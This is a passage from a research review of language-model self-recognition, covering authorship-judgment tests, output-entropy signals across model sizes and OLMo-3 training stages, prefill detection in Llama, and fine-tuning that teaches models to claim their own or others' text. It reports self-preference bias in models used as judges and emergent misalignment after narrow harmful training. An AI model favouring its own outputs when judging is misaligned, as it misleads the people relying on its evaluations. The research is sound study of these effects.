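The three models' training was also linked, because Meta used the 405B model to improve the smaller ones during post-training. If the smaller models learned from its answers, all three may write similarly, making it harder for each to tell its own text from the others'. This affects each model's comparisons with only two others, so it probably has little effect on the averages.

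The Claude models come closest to supporting the prediction. Anthropic doesn't publish parameter counts, but it sells Haiku, Sonnet and Opus as its small, medium and large models, and their pairwise intercepts rise in that order. The two Sonnets have almost the same intercept, although the newer one has an Arena score 67 points higher. Opus 4.1 has a much higher intercept than Sonnet 4.5 although their Arena scores are nearly equal, and the ratings would have to be off by about 120 points to explain the difference. An effect of size would produce this pattern if Opus is the larger model. But the study included only one Opus model, so the difference could equally come from something in how Anthropic trained it.

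GPT models show no consistent effect of size. OpenAI doesn't publish their sizes either, but the "mini" versions are presumably smaller. In pairs, GPT-4o mini scores slightly higher than GPT-4o, and GPT-4.1 slightly higher than GPT-4.1 mini, but the intervals overlap in both cases. The differences are larger for single texts, where GPT-4o mini scores higher than GPT-4o but GPT-4.1 mini scores clearly lower than GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's individual intercept of 0.601 means it would identify its own texts as its own about 20 points more often than those of an equally rated model.

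Among Google's models, the pairwise intercept rises from 0.440 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite to 0.574 for Flash and 0.750 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Gemini 2.5 Pro belongs to a later generation and reasoned before answering, and its individual intercept, 0.514, is lower than Flash's. Written reasoning had no consistent effect on the three models tested with and without it. It lowered the pairwise intercepts of Claude Opus 4.1 and Qwen 3.0 80B and raised that of Moonshot's Kimi K2.

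No family shows a steady rise with size in both formats. Llama 3.1 405B has the lowest pairwise intercept of the three Llamas but the highest individual one. Across all 23 judges, the pairwise and individual intercepts correlate at only about 0.32. They should agree much more closely if both measured one general ability to recognise one's own writing.

### What else could raise an intercept

An intercept above 0.5 shows that quality, as judged by Arena voters, doesn't fully explain the result, but it doesn't show that the model recognised its own style. St. Amand and colleagues did not control for answer length or correctness, or examine which features of the text the judges relied on. Ackerman and Panickssery had found that Llama3-8b-Instruct lost most of its ability to tell its own texts from other chatbots' when the texts were equally long.

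Qwen 3.0 80B has the highest pairwise intercept of any judge, 0.784, but its individual intercept is only 0.514, which means it claims its own texts about 3 points more often than an evenly matched model's. A model that knew its own style well should do better than this when it sees one text at a time. Qwen's best result was on summaries, where the instructions asked for a very long paragraph. If it wrote longer summaries than its rivals and tended to claim the longer text, it would do very well in pairs and much less well when it had no second text for comparison. The study did not test this explanation.

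Another possible explanation, as with the small surplus in the security-question results, is taste: two models with the same Arena score can each prefer their own way of writing. The close match between answers about authorship and answers about quality is consistent with this. Arena Elo can't correct for taste because it measures people's preferences, while the heuristic depends on the judge's.

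Refusals can also help a model recognise its own text. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B refused to answer most of the PKU-SafeRLHF questions, and it recognised its own responses to them much better when shown single texts than when shown pairs. If the model could predict that it often refuses, a refusal would be an obvious sign of its own work. But when a pair contained a refusal and a fuller answer, it may have picked the fuller answer.

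The results for Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4.1 in the individual format, where the model has no second text for comparison, are harder to dismiss. Their intercepts of 0.615 and 0.601 are the highest in that format, and both models were also among the best there against rivals within 20 points. They could still be relying on length or on their own standards of quality, but to apply such a cue to a single text, they need some idea of what their answers are usually like.

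### Why the earlier studies disagreed

The same model can pass one test and fail another, which makes the conflicting findings from 2023 to 2025 less surprising. A group that showed Gemini 2.5 Pro only pairs of texts would have found strong recognition, with an intercept of 0.750, while a group that showed it one text at a time would have found almost none. St. Amand and colleagues conclude that the earlier studies each measured recognition under particular conditions and don't really contradict one another.

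The choice of rival models matters as much as the test format. The quality heuristic would have raised GPT-4's score in the news-summary study by Panickssery and colleagues, where its rivals were mostly weaker, but the heuristic's effect cancelled out across the full set of pairings that Davidson and colleagues tested. So one study could report success and the other failure even if their models behaved the same way.

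The results also help explain why Bai and colleagues found so little self-recognition when they showed models one text at a time. With an even split of texts and balanced scoring, GPT-4.1 showed a clear ability to recognise its own writing, which the earlier scoring could have hidden. Kimi K2, also in both studies, stayed at chance when it answered without reasoning (individual intercept 0.499), so the negative finding held for that model.

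St. Amand and colleagues did not repeat any of the earlier tests with their original models and prompts, and they included no fiction, so they can't explain why GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on fables but lost on summaries. Their newest Claude model dates from September 2025. They also tested models only against text by other models, whereas Llama3-8b-Instruct's clearest successes were against text written by people, and Ackerman and Panickssery based their prediction on those successes.

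## Model size and training stages in open-weight models, measured by output entropy

Most of the results so far depend on how a model answers a question about authorship, and caution, position bias and the quality heuristic can all distort the answer. With open-weight models, researchers can instead measure how confidently a model predicts the next token as it reads its own text and other models' text. In May 2026, G. and Lindsey did this for eleven models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, and for one model at four points in its training. Larger models were more confident on their own text relative to other models' text. This is the clearest support so far for the prediction about scale, but it concerns the models' token predictions, not their stated judgments about authorship.

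### Output entropy as a sign of recognition

At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Output entropy measures how widely it spreads that probability:

H = −Σ p(token) × log p(token)

The sum covers every token in the model's vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If each has a probability of 0.5, the entropy is −(0.5 × log 0.5 + 0.5 × log 0.5) = 0.69 nats. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.33 nats, and if they are 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.06. Raising e to the power H gives the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy, which is 2 for the even split and about 1.4 for the 0.9/0.1 split.

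Entropy is related to perplexity, but entropy depends only on the model's predictions, while perplexity also depends on which tokens actually came next. A model that is confident and wrong therefore has low entropy but high perplexity.

Researchers measure a model's entropy on a stored text by running the model over it and averaging H over every token. If a model's entropy is reliably lower on its own text than on other models' text, its predictions contain information about who wrote the text. G. and Lindsey call this implicit recognition. An outside observer could use the entropy to identify the author, but the model itself may not use it.

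There is reason to expect such a signal after post-training. Every token an assistant produces becomes part of its next input, so it could benefit from registering that it is the one writing. It might then commit to a plan and keep its predictions narrow, which would reduce the noise from sampling one token at a time.

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web pages. Authorship alone can't explain this gap, because web pages also differ from chat answers in content and format.

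### Testing every model on every other model's text

For a fairer comparison, G. and Lindsey collected answers to the same 20 questions, such as "How do vaccines work?", from five models: Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, DeepSeek-67B-Chat, Yi-1.5-34B-Chat and Gemma-2-27B-it. The researchers then gave Llama all the answers in three formats: in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn and as plain text without chat markers. Llama's entropy was lowest on its own answers in every format, and the gap was widest in the assistant's turn.

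One objection is that Llama's answers might be easier for any model to predict. To check this, the researchers had all five models read all five sets of answers in the assistant's turn. Suppose entropy depended only on how uncertain the reader generally is and how difficult the writer's text is:

H(reader, writer) = uncertainty of reader + difficulty of writer's text.

Each of the five readers had its lowest entropy on its own answers. A reader's general uncertainty can't explain this, because it is the same for every text and so doesn't affect which one has the lowest entropy. If the readers differed only in general uncertainty, all five would have had their lowest entropy on the same writer's answers. If each reader's lowest value had fallen on a random writer, all five would have matched themselves only once in 5⁵ = 3,125 tries.

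The pattern also held when the researchers told all five models to write and read as a pirate, or as a scientist. In a separate test, they had Llama read text it had written in the same character or a different one. Its output entropy was lower when the characters matched, and lowest when it wrote and read as the ordinary assistant.

Llama's base model showed almost no gap when it read the same answers. This is weaker evidence about post-training than it seems, because the assistant, not the base model, had written those answers. A later comparison using OLMo-3 avoids this problem by testing each version of the model on its own writing.

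### The size series

G. and Lindsey then compared models of four approximate sizes. Each model read its own answers to the 20 questions and those of the five models above.

| Approximate size | Models | Entropy advantage on own text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Gemma-2-2B-it, Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct | About zero, or slightly negative |
| 8 billion | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | Larger than at 2 billion |
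| 30 billion | Gemma-2-27B-it, Yi-1.5-34B-Chat, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct | Larger than at 8 billion |
| 70 billion | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, DeepSeek-67B-Chat | 0.1 to 0.4 nats |

An advantage of 0.1 nats means the model's uncertainty on other models' text is equivalent to choosing among about 10% more equally likely tokens than on its own text. An advantage of 0.4 nats is equivalent to about 50% more. The paper's abstract describes entropy as three to four times lower on a model's own output "across model families and size classes", but that can't apply to this comparison, because the smallest models showed no advantage.

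The series has only two or three models at each size, and they come from different companies, so a difference between sizes could partly reflect differences in training. Qwen 2.5 is the only family that appears at all four sizes.

The choice of comparison texts could also exaggerate the trend. All of them came from five models with at least 27 billion parameters, and only those five read one another's answers. A 2-billion-parameter model may write text that is harder for any model to predict than a 70-billion-parameter model's text, which would hide an advantage it had on its own text. For most of the smaller models, the comparison models also included a larger one from the same family, such as Qwen-2.5-72B for Qwen-2.5-7B, which may write similarly. Neither problem easily explains the increase from 30 to 70 billion parameters, because the comparison models were about those sizes. The trend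 is probably real, but it may be less steep than it looks.

### Four stages of OLMo-3

To see when the signal appears in training, G. and Lindsey tested the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 base model and the versions after SFT, DPO and RLVR. They gave each version its own answers and those of the same five comparison models.

| Version | Own text in the assistant's turn | Own text in the user's turn or without chat markers |
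|---|---|---|
| Base model | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| After SFT | Lower entropy than on others' text | Higher entropy than on others' text |
| After DPO | Lower | Lower |
| After RLVR | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with the gap widening most here |

SFT therefore produced a signal that depended on the assistant's marker, and DPO extended it to text in any position. RLVR widened the gap modestly.

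Other models wrote most of the text used in the two training stages that created the signal in OLMo-3. This is relevant to Ackerman and Panickssery's idea that Llama3-8b-Instruct learned to recognise its writing from exposure to its own output.

The Think version of OLMo 3 writes out its reasoning before it answers. According to the developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), its SFT used about 2.25 million examples. DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote most of the answers that the developers generated for this stage. For DPO, the developers paired answers by Qwen 3 32B with worse ones by the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. OLMo learned from its own answers only in the last stage, RLVR.

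There is also an Instruct version, which answers without that reasoning. G. and Lindsey do not specify which version they tested, but the point probably holds for both. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo 3's DPO data consists of 125,000 pairs built on the same strong-against-weak principle, 125,000 pairs of answers from a pool of 23 open models, judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 pairs of longer conversations.

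The base model had also seen a good deal of AI writing, because the developers trained it on reasoning written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini late in pretraining. So exposure to AI writing was not enough to produce the signal, nor did the signal require exposure to the model's own text.

The experiment does not show whether OLMo's signal was specific to its own text after SFT. The comparison texts came from Llama, Qwen 2.5, Gemma, DeepSeek-67B-Chat and Yi, none of which wrote most of the Think version's SFT answers. A model trained to imitate QwQ might have equally low entropy on QwQ's answers, because it would be responding to a familiar style that it shares with its teacher. Measuring the SFT version's entropy on answers by QwQ and DeepSeek R1 would test this.

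The comparison also covers only one model, whose training stages came in a fixed order. It shows DPO's effect only when it follows SFT, and it can't separate the effect of RLVR's method from that of longer training.

### Why other models' answers may be enough

G. and Lindsey find it surprising that training on other authors' text helps a model distinguish its own. They suggest that a feedback loop between surprise and entropy could explain this.

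The surprise of a token is S = −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it before it appeared. When a model samples from its own predictions, each token appears as often as the model expects, so its average surprise equals its entropy:

average S = Σ p × (−log p) = H.

If another author picks tokens with different probabilities, q, the reader's average surprise becomes Σ q × (−log p), where p is the probability the reader gives each token. For example, if a reader gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, its average surprise on its own text is 0.33 nats. If another author uses those tokens 60% and 40% of the time, the reader's average surprise is 0.6 × 0.105 + 0.4 × 2.303 = 0.98 nats, about three times as much.

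The next step is that surprising tokens make a model less certain about what follows. To measure this, the researchers took a fixed passage, added one token from a chosen rank in Llama-3.1-70B's predictions, and recorded how far the entropy of the next prediction moved from H. The result roughly followed a straight line:

change in H / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β.

The sensitivity, a, was similar for the base model reading web text, the assistant reading web text and the assistant starting a chat reply. But β was close to zero on web text and strongly negative in chat, so entropy fell in chat even when a token's surprisal matched its expected value. The chat measurements all came from the first token of a reply, where uncertainty about how to begin may be unusually high, so β could be less negative later in the reply.

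The researchers also changed surprise directly, by finding the internal activity that corresponds to different levels of surprise and pushing Llama's activity towards a chosen level. Output entropy rose when they pushed towards high surprise and fell when they pushed towards low surprise. The same kind of intervention on Llama's internal representation of entropy had almost no effect, changing output entropy by 0.04 nats in chat.

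Together, these findings suggest how SFT could create the signal. Training on assistant answers makes the model more confident whenever it writes as the assistant, whoever wrote the examples. Its own answers then contain few unexpected tokens, which lowers its entropy further, and the effect builds up over the text. Another model's answer contains more unexpected tokens, which keep interrupting this process.

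G. and Lindsey offer this as one possible explanation and say they lack a complete account. If it is right, the signal doesn't require a stored description of the model's own style. The signal could also grow with size if larger models are more confident in their own answers, since that would widen the gap without the models containing any more information about how they write.

The feedback loop doesn't explain why DPO extended the signal beyond the assistant's turn. G. and Lindsey suggest that DPO may have done so because it rewards a preference between answers instead of accurate prediction. The OLMo developers got opposite results from the two kinds of training. Further SFT on Qwen 3 32B's answers made their model worse, but training it to prefer those answers to much weaker ones improved it.

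### Reporting a prefill

The same study tested whether Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct could report that someone else had begun its answer. A prefill is text placed at the start of an answer as if the model had written it. The researchers told Llama there was a 50% chance of a prefill. It had to answer a question, examine its answer and finish with a verdict of "PREFILLED" or "NOT PREFILLED".

An assistant seems to settle on a topic before it starts writing, and the test relies on this. Asked 50 times to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, the assistant kept returning to a few choices, while the base model's answers varied much more. The same was true for seven other subjects, including sports, philosophers and inventions. A prefill such as "Haggis is" can conflict with the food the model was about to choose. In all eight subjects, a conflicting prefill raised the assistant's entropy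 over the rest of the answer.

To find out how Llama reached its verdicts, the researchers changed its record of the question. As a model reads, it stores numbers for each token, called keys and values, which it uses when it processes later tokens. The researchers replaced the stored numbers for one question with those for another of the same length, leaving the answer as it was:

- **Creating a false alarm.** Llama chose a food freely and correctly reported no prefill. The researchers then replaced the stored numbers for "Think of a food" with those for "Describe haggis". The answer no longer matched the stored question, and Llama reported a prefill. This worked in all eight subjects for at least one timing of the swap.
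- **Hiding a real prefill.** Llama was asked to think of a food but had an answer beginning with haggis, and it reported the prefill. When the researchers swapped in the numbers for "Describe haggis", the answer matched and the report disappeared. In the five subjects where short prefills reliably triggered a report, the probability of "PREFILLED" started between 0.56 and 0.99. It fell below 0.01 in four of them and to 0.16 in the other.

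The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before Llama began to examine it. Any effect the prefill had on entropy during the answer had already occurred, so Llama must have compared the question with the answer when it produced its verdict.

The researchers then separated the effect of the swap on the internal directions that represent entropy and surprise from its effect on everything else. The entropy and surprise part alone left the verdict unchanged, while the remainder alone reproduced the whole effect. So a conflicting prefill both raises Llama's entropy and allows it to report the prefill, but the report doesn't depend on the representations behind the entropy signal.

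This is good evidence about prefill reports in one model, but reporting a prefill is not quite the same as recognising one's own writing. Llama itself had written the prefills in answer to the more specific questions. "PREFILLED" was the correct answer because the opening had not come from Llama's answer to this question, and the style gave no clue of another author. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a similar comparison between intention and output in Claude, and likewise offers it only as a possible explanation of self-recognition.

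### Two findings about perplexity

G. and Lindsey think separate mechanisms could reconcile two earlier results. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared language models' judgments of chatbot answers with people's. In their first perplexity analysis, four of six open models favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For those four, whether the judge had written one of the answers made little difference after accounting for perplexity. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that models may prefer their own text mainly because it is predictable to them.

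Ackerman and Panickssery, by contrast, found that perplexity was almost unrelated to Llama3-8b-Instruct's claims of authorship. Both findings can be true if familiarity affects a model's confidence and preferences through one mechanism, while its answers about authorship come from another.

St. Amand and colleagues, however, found that in pairwise tests models mostly claimed to have written whichever answer they rated higher. If models also rate predictable answers higher, their claims of authorship should depend on perplexity too. Llama3-8b-Instruct's claims did not, and one possible reason is that Ackerman and Panickssery used many human comparison texts, while the other two studies compared chatbots' answers. Each of the three studies measured only two of the three quantities (perplexity, preference and claimed authorship), so none can show how all three are related in one model.

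### What the assistant-persona paper adds

G.'s companion paper of June 2026 also complicates the separation. It relates entropy to the assistant's answers about who wrote a summary. It covers only Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, so it has no evidence about size and doesn't compare training stages.

For each of 22 characters, such as the librarian and the pirate, G. compared the assistant's claims of authorship with an entropy gap:

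gap = assistant's entropy on the character's text − character's entropy on its own text.

Across characters, the assistant claimed fewer summaries as its own when the entropy gap was larger, with a correlation of −0.81. This doesn't show that one causes the other, since a pirate's summaries are both hard for the assistant to predict and obviously unlike its own.

An intervention provides stronger evidence of a connection. G. took an internal direction related to entropy and pushed the model's activity along it while the model judged 20 of its own summaries and 20 human ones. Without the push, the model gave the answer "Me" an average probability of 0.85 for its own summaries and 0.16 for the human ones. A strong push towards low entropy raised both to about 0.99, and a strong push towards high entropy lowered both to about 0.05.

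So representations of entropy can affect what a model says about authorship, even though they played no part in its prefill reports. This resembles the effect of Ackerman and Panickssery's "self" vector, which made Llama3-8b-Instruct more or less willing to claim any text. The model doesn't seem to simply claim whatever it reads with low entropy. When G. pushed only the activity for the summary itself, the probability of "Me" for the model's own summaries fell to about 0.06, whichever direction G. pushed. The push worked as expected when G. applied it to the instructions before the summary.

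G. also tested the idea that the assistant recognises its text by comparing its own predictions with those the base model would have made before post-training. For characters close to the assistant, the base model's entropy ranked between 11th and 19th of the 23 standards of comparison G. used. This poor result leaves open what the assistant compares its own text with, if anything.

### Why a stronger signal need not mean better answers

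The size series shows that larger models' predictions contain more information about authorship. Their answers improve only if they use that information when asked, and several results suggest they often don't.

Zhou and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek model of the same size. Given one text at a time, the models were right about authorship only 39.4% and 48.8% of the time on average. Correcting their answers using their internal activity, as with Llama 3.1 8B, raised accuracy to 83.3% and 88.0%. These large gains show that the models used little of the information they already had, so more information would not necessarily have helped them.

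The position of the text also affects the two measures differently. G. and Lindsey found the widest entropy gap for text in the assistant's turn. St. Amand and colleagues found that the median accuracy of models' answers was lower for text in that turn than for text in the user's message. If the answers relied mainly on the entropy signal, they should have been more accurate for text in the assistant's turn.

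Both studies also included the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The entropy advantage grew between those two sizes in the series as a whole, but after St. Amand and colleagues corrected for quality, the two models did about equally well at picking their own text from a pair.

The signal and the ability to report it may also emerge at different training stages. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested versions of OLMo-3.1-32B from successive training stages on a related task, in which researchers add a concept such as "bread" to a model's internal activity and ask whether it detects an injected thought. The base model and the SFT version could not tell trials with an injection from trials without one. The DPO version was the first that could, with a detection rate 9.8 percentage points higher than its false alarm rate.

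The benefit seems to have come from the contrast between better and worse answers. Starting from the SFT version, the researchers trained copies on 5,000 pairs of answers. The rate of correct reports was 14.4 points above the false-alarm rate after ordinary DPO, but 13.5 points below it after SFT on just the better answers. Shuffling the pairs removed nearly all of the benefit of DPO. Detecting an injected concept differs from recognising one's own text, but both require a model to report on something unusual in its internal activity. In OLMo-3, the entropy signal had already appeared after SFT.

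G. and Lindsey measured entropy across eleven models and four stages of OLMo-3, but they tested explicit reports only in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and only for prefills. A direct test would ask the same models the usual authorship question about the same texts.

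## Training a model to recognise its own text

A model that fails to recognise its own text may be unable to do the task, or its training may never have required it. To find out which, researchers have fine-tuned models on examples of the task. A few hundred examples raised some models' scores by more than the gaps between most models in the earlier comparisons. But the gains did not always carry over to new material, and one small model learned very little.

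### Five hundred news articles

Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with their own code. For each of 500 articles, they paired the model's own summary separately with a person's summary and with one from each of two other models. Each training example contained the article, two summaries and the correct answer, "1" or "2", for which summary the model had written. They trained separate copies on the BBC articles and on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, then tested every copy on 500 new articles from each collection.

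They reported that both models became more than 90% accurate. Their detailed results roughly support this for GPT-3.5 but not for Llama 2. The score in the table is the average probability GPT-3.5 gave to its own summary. The last two columns show how often each model chose its own summary in both orders.

| Trained on | Tested on | GPT-3.5, score | GPT-3.5, own text in both orders | Llama 2, own text in both orders |
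|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | BBC | 0.535 | 26.9% | 8.7% |
| BBC | BBC | 0.896 | 84.8% | 65.4% |
| CNN and Daily Mail | BBC | 0.764 | 66.7% | 3.5% |
| Nothing | CNN and Daily Mail | 0.481 | 14.9% | 0% |
| CNN and Daily Mail | CNN and Daily Mail | 0.959 | 93.2% | 3.5% |
| BBC | CNN and Daily Mail | 0.738 | 65.1% | 6.1% |

GPT-3.5 improved greatly on the collection of articles it had trained on and kept much of the gain on the other one. Llama 2 improved only when the researchers trained and tested it on BBC articles. In the other three combinations of training and test collections, it changed its choice on about 92% of pairs when they swapped the order of the summaries. Its probability scores are hard to trust, because a copy trained to answer "1" every time should score 0.5, but its published score on the CNN and Daily Mail articles is 0.949.

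Training on pairs also helped GPT-3.5 with single texts. After training on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, its score on single summaries of those articles rose from 0.518 to 0.888 against human summaries and from 0.498 to 0.806 against Claude 2's. None of the training text came from Claude 2, so GPT-3.5 must have learned more than how to reject the authors it trained against. Llama 2's scores on single texts stayed between 0.46 and 0.51.

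### What the control tasks show about length

Panickssery and colleagues also trained copies of both models on unrelated control tasks, such as choosing the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one. They did this to test whether any training on pairs of summaries would have the same effect.

A model might learn to recognise its own summaries by length alone. A copy of GPT-3.5 trained to choose the longer of two CNN and Daily Mail summaries scored 0.169 when asked which one it had written. It had apparently kept choosing the longer summary, and GPT-3.5's own were usually shorter. Always choosing the shorter summary would therefore score about 1 − 0.169 = 0.83 on this dataset.

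Length can't explain why the training carried over to BBC articles, though. The copy trained on authorship scored 0.764 there, compared with 0.574 for the copy trained on length. Always claiming the shorter summary would therefore score about 0.43.

The controls also cast doubt on the effect of very small training sets. Training GPT-3.5 on ten examples of BBC summaries raised its score on that collection from 0.535 to 0.674, but training it to count vowels also raised the score, to 0.600. Much of the gain from ten examples may have come from practice at comparing two summaries.

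### Training on one format or task and testing on another

St. Amand and colleagues fine-tuned three newer open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.0 30B. They used LoRA, which adds a small number of parameters to a model and trains only those. For each kind of task, they used answers to 100 new requests, with 80% for training and the rest for validation.

Each copy trained on one combination of task and format and was tested on others. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points. For the first four rows, the copies had trained on ordinary ShareGPT requests in the other formats. For the last four, they had trained on the other tasks, with pairs in the user's message.

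| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen 3.0 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, user's message | +7 | +2 | +56 |
| Single texts, user's message | +13 | −5 | +20 |
| Pairs, assistant turns | +7 | +7 | +50 |
| Single texts, assistant turns | +4 | 0 | +13 |
| Summaries (WikiSum) | +32 | +7 | −17 |
| Code (BigCodeBench) | 0 | −11 | +33 |
| Safety questions (PKU-SafeRLHF) | +54 | +22 | −28 |
| Ordinary requests (ShareGPT) | +15 | +30 | +18 |

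Most of the changes are positive, and St. Amand and colleagues conclude that the models learned general features of their own writing. The exceptions make "general" too strong for any one model. Training on prose did not change how well Llama recognised its own code, and it made GPT-OSS worse at recognising its own code. Qwen improved on code but got worse on summaries and safety questions.

Code may carry over poorly because a problem's requirements limit how a model can write its answer and habits such as opening remarks matter less. That wouldn't explain Qwen's results. Qwen may have learned a cue that pointed to its own text in some tasks and to its rival's in others, as length did for GPT-3.5. The researchers did not examine which features the models used.

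Even so, training improved recognition far more than information in the prompt did. Bai and colleagues had found that telling models who might have written the text made little difference.

### Learning to claim another model's text

St. Amand and colleagues also ran the training with the wrong author marked as correct. They trained GPT-OSS 20B to label Qwen 3.0 30B's text as its own, and trained Qwen to do the same with GPT-OSS 120B's text. They didn't use GPT-OSS 20B's text for Qwen because Qwen could already distinguish it from its own too easily.

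The false identity also carried over to new material. After training on pairs of ordinary requests, GPT-OSS claimed Qwen's text as its own more often on summaries (by 28 points), code (43) and safety questions (37). Qwen claimed GPT-OSS 120B's summaries 75 points more often and its answers to safety questions 95 points more often, but claimed its code 5 points less often.

The 95-point rise means Qwen claimed at most 5% of those answers as its own before training. But GPT-OSS 120B refused most of the safety questions, so a very simple cue, such as a short answer, could have been enough to tell the answers apart.

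These results imply that "self", as these tests measure it, is partly a learned label. GPT-OSS has no special information about how Qwen writes, yet training on a small set of examples taught it to label Qwen's text as its own. A model could learn to recognise its actual output from labelled examples and ordinary features of style too. The experiment doesn't show that models without this training recognise their text this way, and some may use information about their own predictions that they lack for other models' text.

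Changing a model's instructions can also change which text it claims as its own, without any training. G. had Llama-3.1-70B judge summaries while playing each of 22 characters. On average, a character claimed its own summaries with a probability of 0.78, and no other judge claimed them more readily. But characters sometimes claimed each other's summaries too. The pirate claimed the dragon's with a probability of 0.97, while the dragon claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30.

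When the model played a character very unlike the usual assistant, the best predictor of whether it claimed a text as its own was usually how far its output entropy on that text fell below the assistant's. Claiming a text may have meant something like "this is more typical of my character than of the usual assistant". If so, post-training gives the model a default identity, and a prompt can shift the model away from it.

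### The effect on self-preference

Training a model to recognise its own text generally makes it prefer that text. Panickssery and colleagues found a roughly linear relationship between recognition and preference scores, and GPT-3.5's preference for its own CNN and Daily Mail summaries rose from 0.431 to 0.970 after training on that collection. But models trained on control tasks showed the same relationship. The copy trained to choose longer summaries, for example, scored 0.169 for recognition and 0.188 for preference. Training a model on any question about pairs may therefore lead it to answer other questions about pairs in the same way. St. Amand and colleagues used a test less like the training task, AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a model ranks its own and other models' answers to 805 instructions. After training on pairs of ordinary requests, GPT-OSS moved its own answers up by an average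 of 0.76 ranks and Qwen by 0.45, while Llama moved its own down in five of seven training conditions. Training a model to identify another model's text as its own had a similar effect, with GPT-OSS moving Qwen's answers up by 1.14 ranks and Qwen moving GPT-OSS 120B's up by 0.33. This is better evidence that labelling text as a model's own affects its preference, though learning to like the other model's style would produce the same result.

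### Training that removes the ability

Fine-tuning can also destroy recognition, even when the training examples have nothing to do with authorship. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-32B and ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B become broadly harmful after training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or dangerous medical advice. In all but one combination of model and training data, this training reduced the model's accuracy at picking its own news summary to about chance.

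Results for GPT-4.1 also show that a model can name itself correctly without recognising its writing. Tagade and colleagues asked each model "Who are you?" 100 times. After training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 still gave largely accurate and consistent answers, but its recognition score had fallen.

The harmful training could have caused the fall by making the models worse at comparing texts in general, or more likely to choose by position, so the fall doesn't prove that they lost a sense of their own style. Whatever the cause, a recognition score can depend heavily on the last few thousand examples a model trained on.

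The researchers also trained the models on 2,000 pairs of summaries, one by the model itself and one by Claude. This reduced the damage from later harmful training in most of the cases they tested. They note that the effect doesn't depend on whether the task involves real self-knowledge.

### Turning an internal signal into an answer

Zhou and colleagues, in the work on "cognitive surgery" mentioned earlier, improved a model's answers without changing its parameters. Their method works on one text at a time and has four steps:

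1. They record the model's internal activity as it reads texts it wrote and texts by someone else.
2. For each of the two groups, they find the 64 directions that capture most of the activity.
3. For a new text, they measure how strongly its activity lies along each set of directions. The set with the stronger match decides the author.
4. They push the model's activity towards the corresponding answer.

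The last step replaces the activity h with h + αd, where d is the direction in the output layer that favours the chosen answer and α sets how much of d is added. α was set to 100, and larger values made almost no difference.

All three models tested became more accurate, but Llama 3.1 8B gained less than half as much as Qwen3-8B or the DeepSeek model. Directions built from a model's own text and ChatGPT's also helped it judge text by models whose text wasn't used to build them.

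The method needs labelled examples of the model's own writing, so it is a form of training even though the model itself doesn't change. The features that separate the two groups of texts also may not be specific to self-recognition. One could test this by using Qwen's activity to identify Llama's writing. If that worked equally well, the signal would be ordinary information about style.

All three models have about 8 billion parameters, so size can't explain why Llama gained less. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's internal activity, which differs less clearly between its own texts and others. But another version of their paper reports average accuracies of 97 to 99% for three models. If these are the same three, most of Llama's shortfall came from the method.

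### What this means for comparisons of size

Fine-tuning reversed one of the early results that seemed to support the prediction that larger models recognise their own writing better. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4 was well ahead of GPT-3.5 on both news collections. GPT-3.5 overtook this untuned GPT-4 when Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned it on the collection it was tested on. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on one collection and tested it on the other, it still beat the untuned GPT-4 on the BBC articles and nearly matched it on the other collection.

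A gap between two model families could therefore reflect their training data more than their size. St. Amand and colleagues suggest that models might learn to recognise their own text by accident when post-training includes related tasks. But no one has shown that this caused the differences among the 21 models in their study, and makers of closed models rarely publish enough about their data for anyone to check.

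Llama 2's results are the main evidence that training data alone doesn't explain how well a model learns to recognise its own text. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 trained on summaries of the same articles, but Llama 2 learned much less, so a model may need a certain size or general ability before such examples help. However, the training methods also differed, which weakens the comparison. The researchers trained Llama 2 for a single pass with its parameters stored at reduced precision, while OpenAI's service used its own method for GPT-3.5.

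The results for Llama 3.1 8B make a simple size limit less likely. The model is only slightly larger than Llama 2, yet it gained an average of 25 points on tasks it had not trained on, compared with 12 for GPT-OSS 20B and less than 2 for Qwen 3.0 30B. On formats they had not trained on, Llama 3.1 gained an average of 8 points, GPT-OSS 1 and Qwen 35. Larger models did not consistently gain more on either measure.

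Some of Llama's gains may be easier to achieve than they look. In the 21-model comparison, it scored below chance on the safety questions, where the quality heuristic would lead it to mistake stronger models' answers for its own. Training could raise its score a lot just by correcting that mistake. Models that already scored well had less room to improve, so gains are a poor measure of how readily a model learns.

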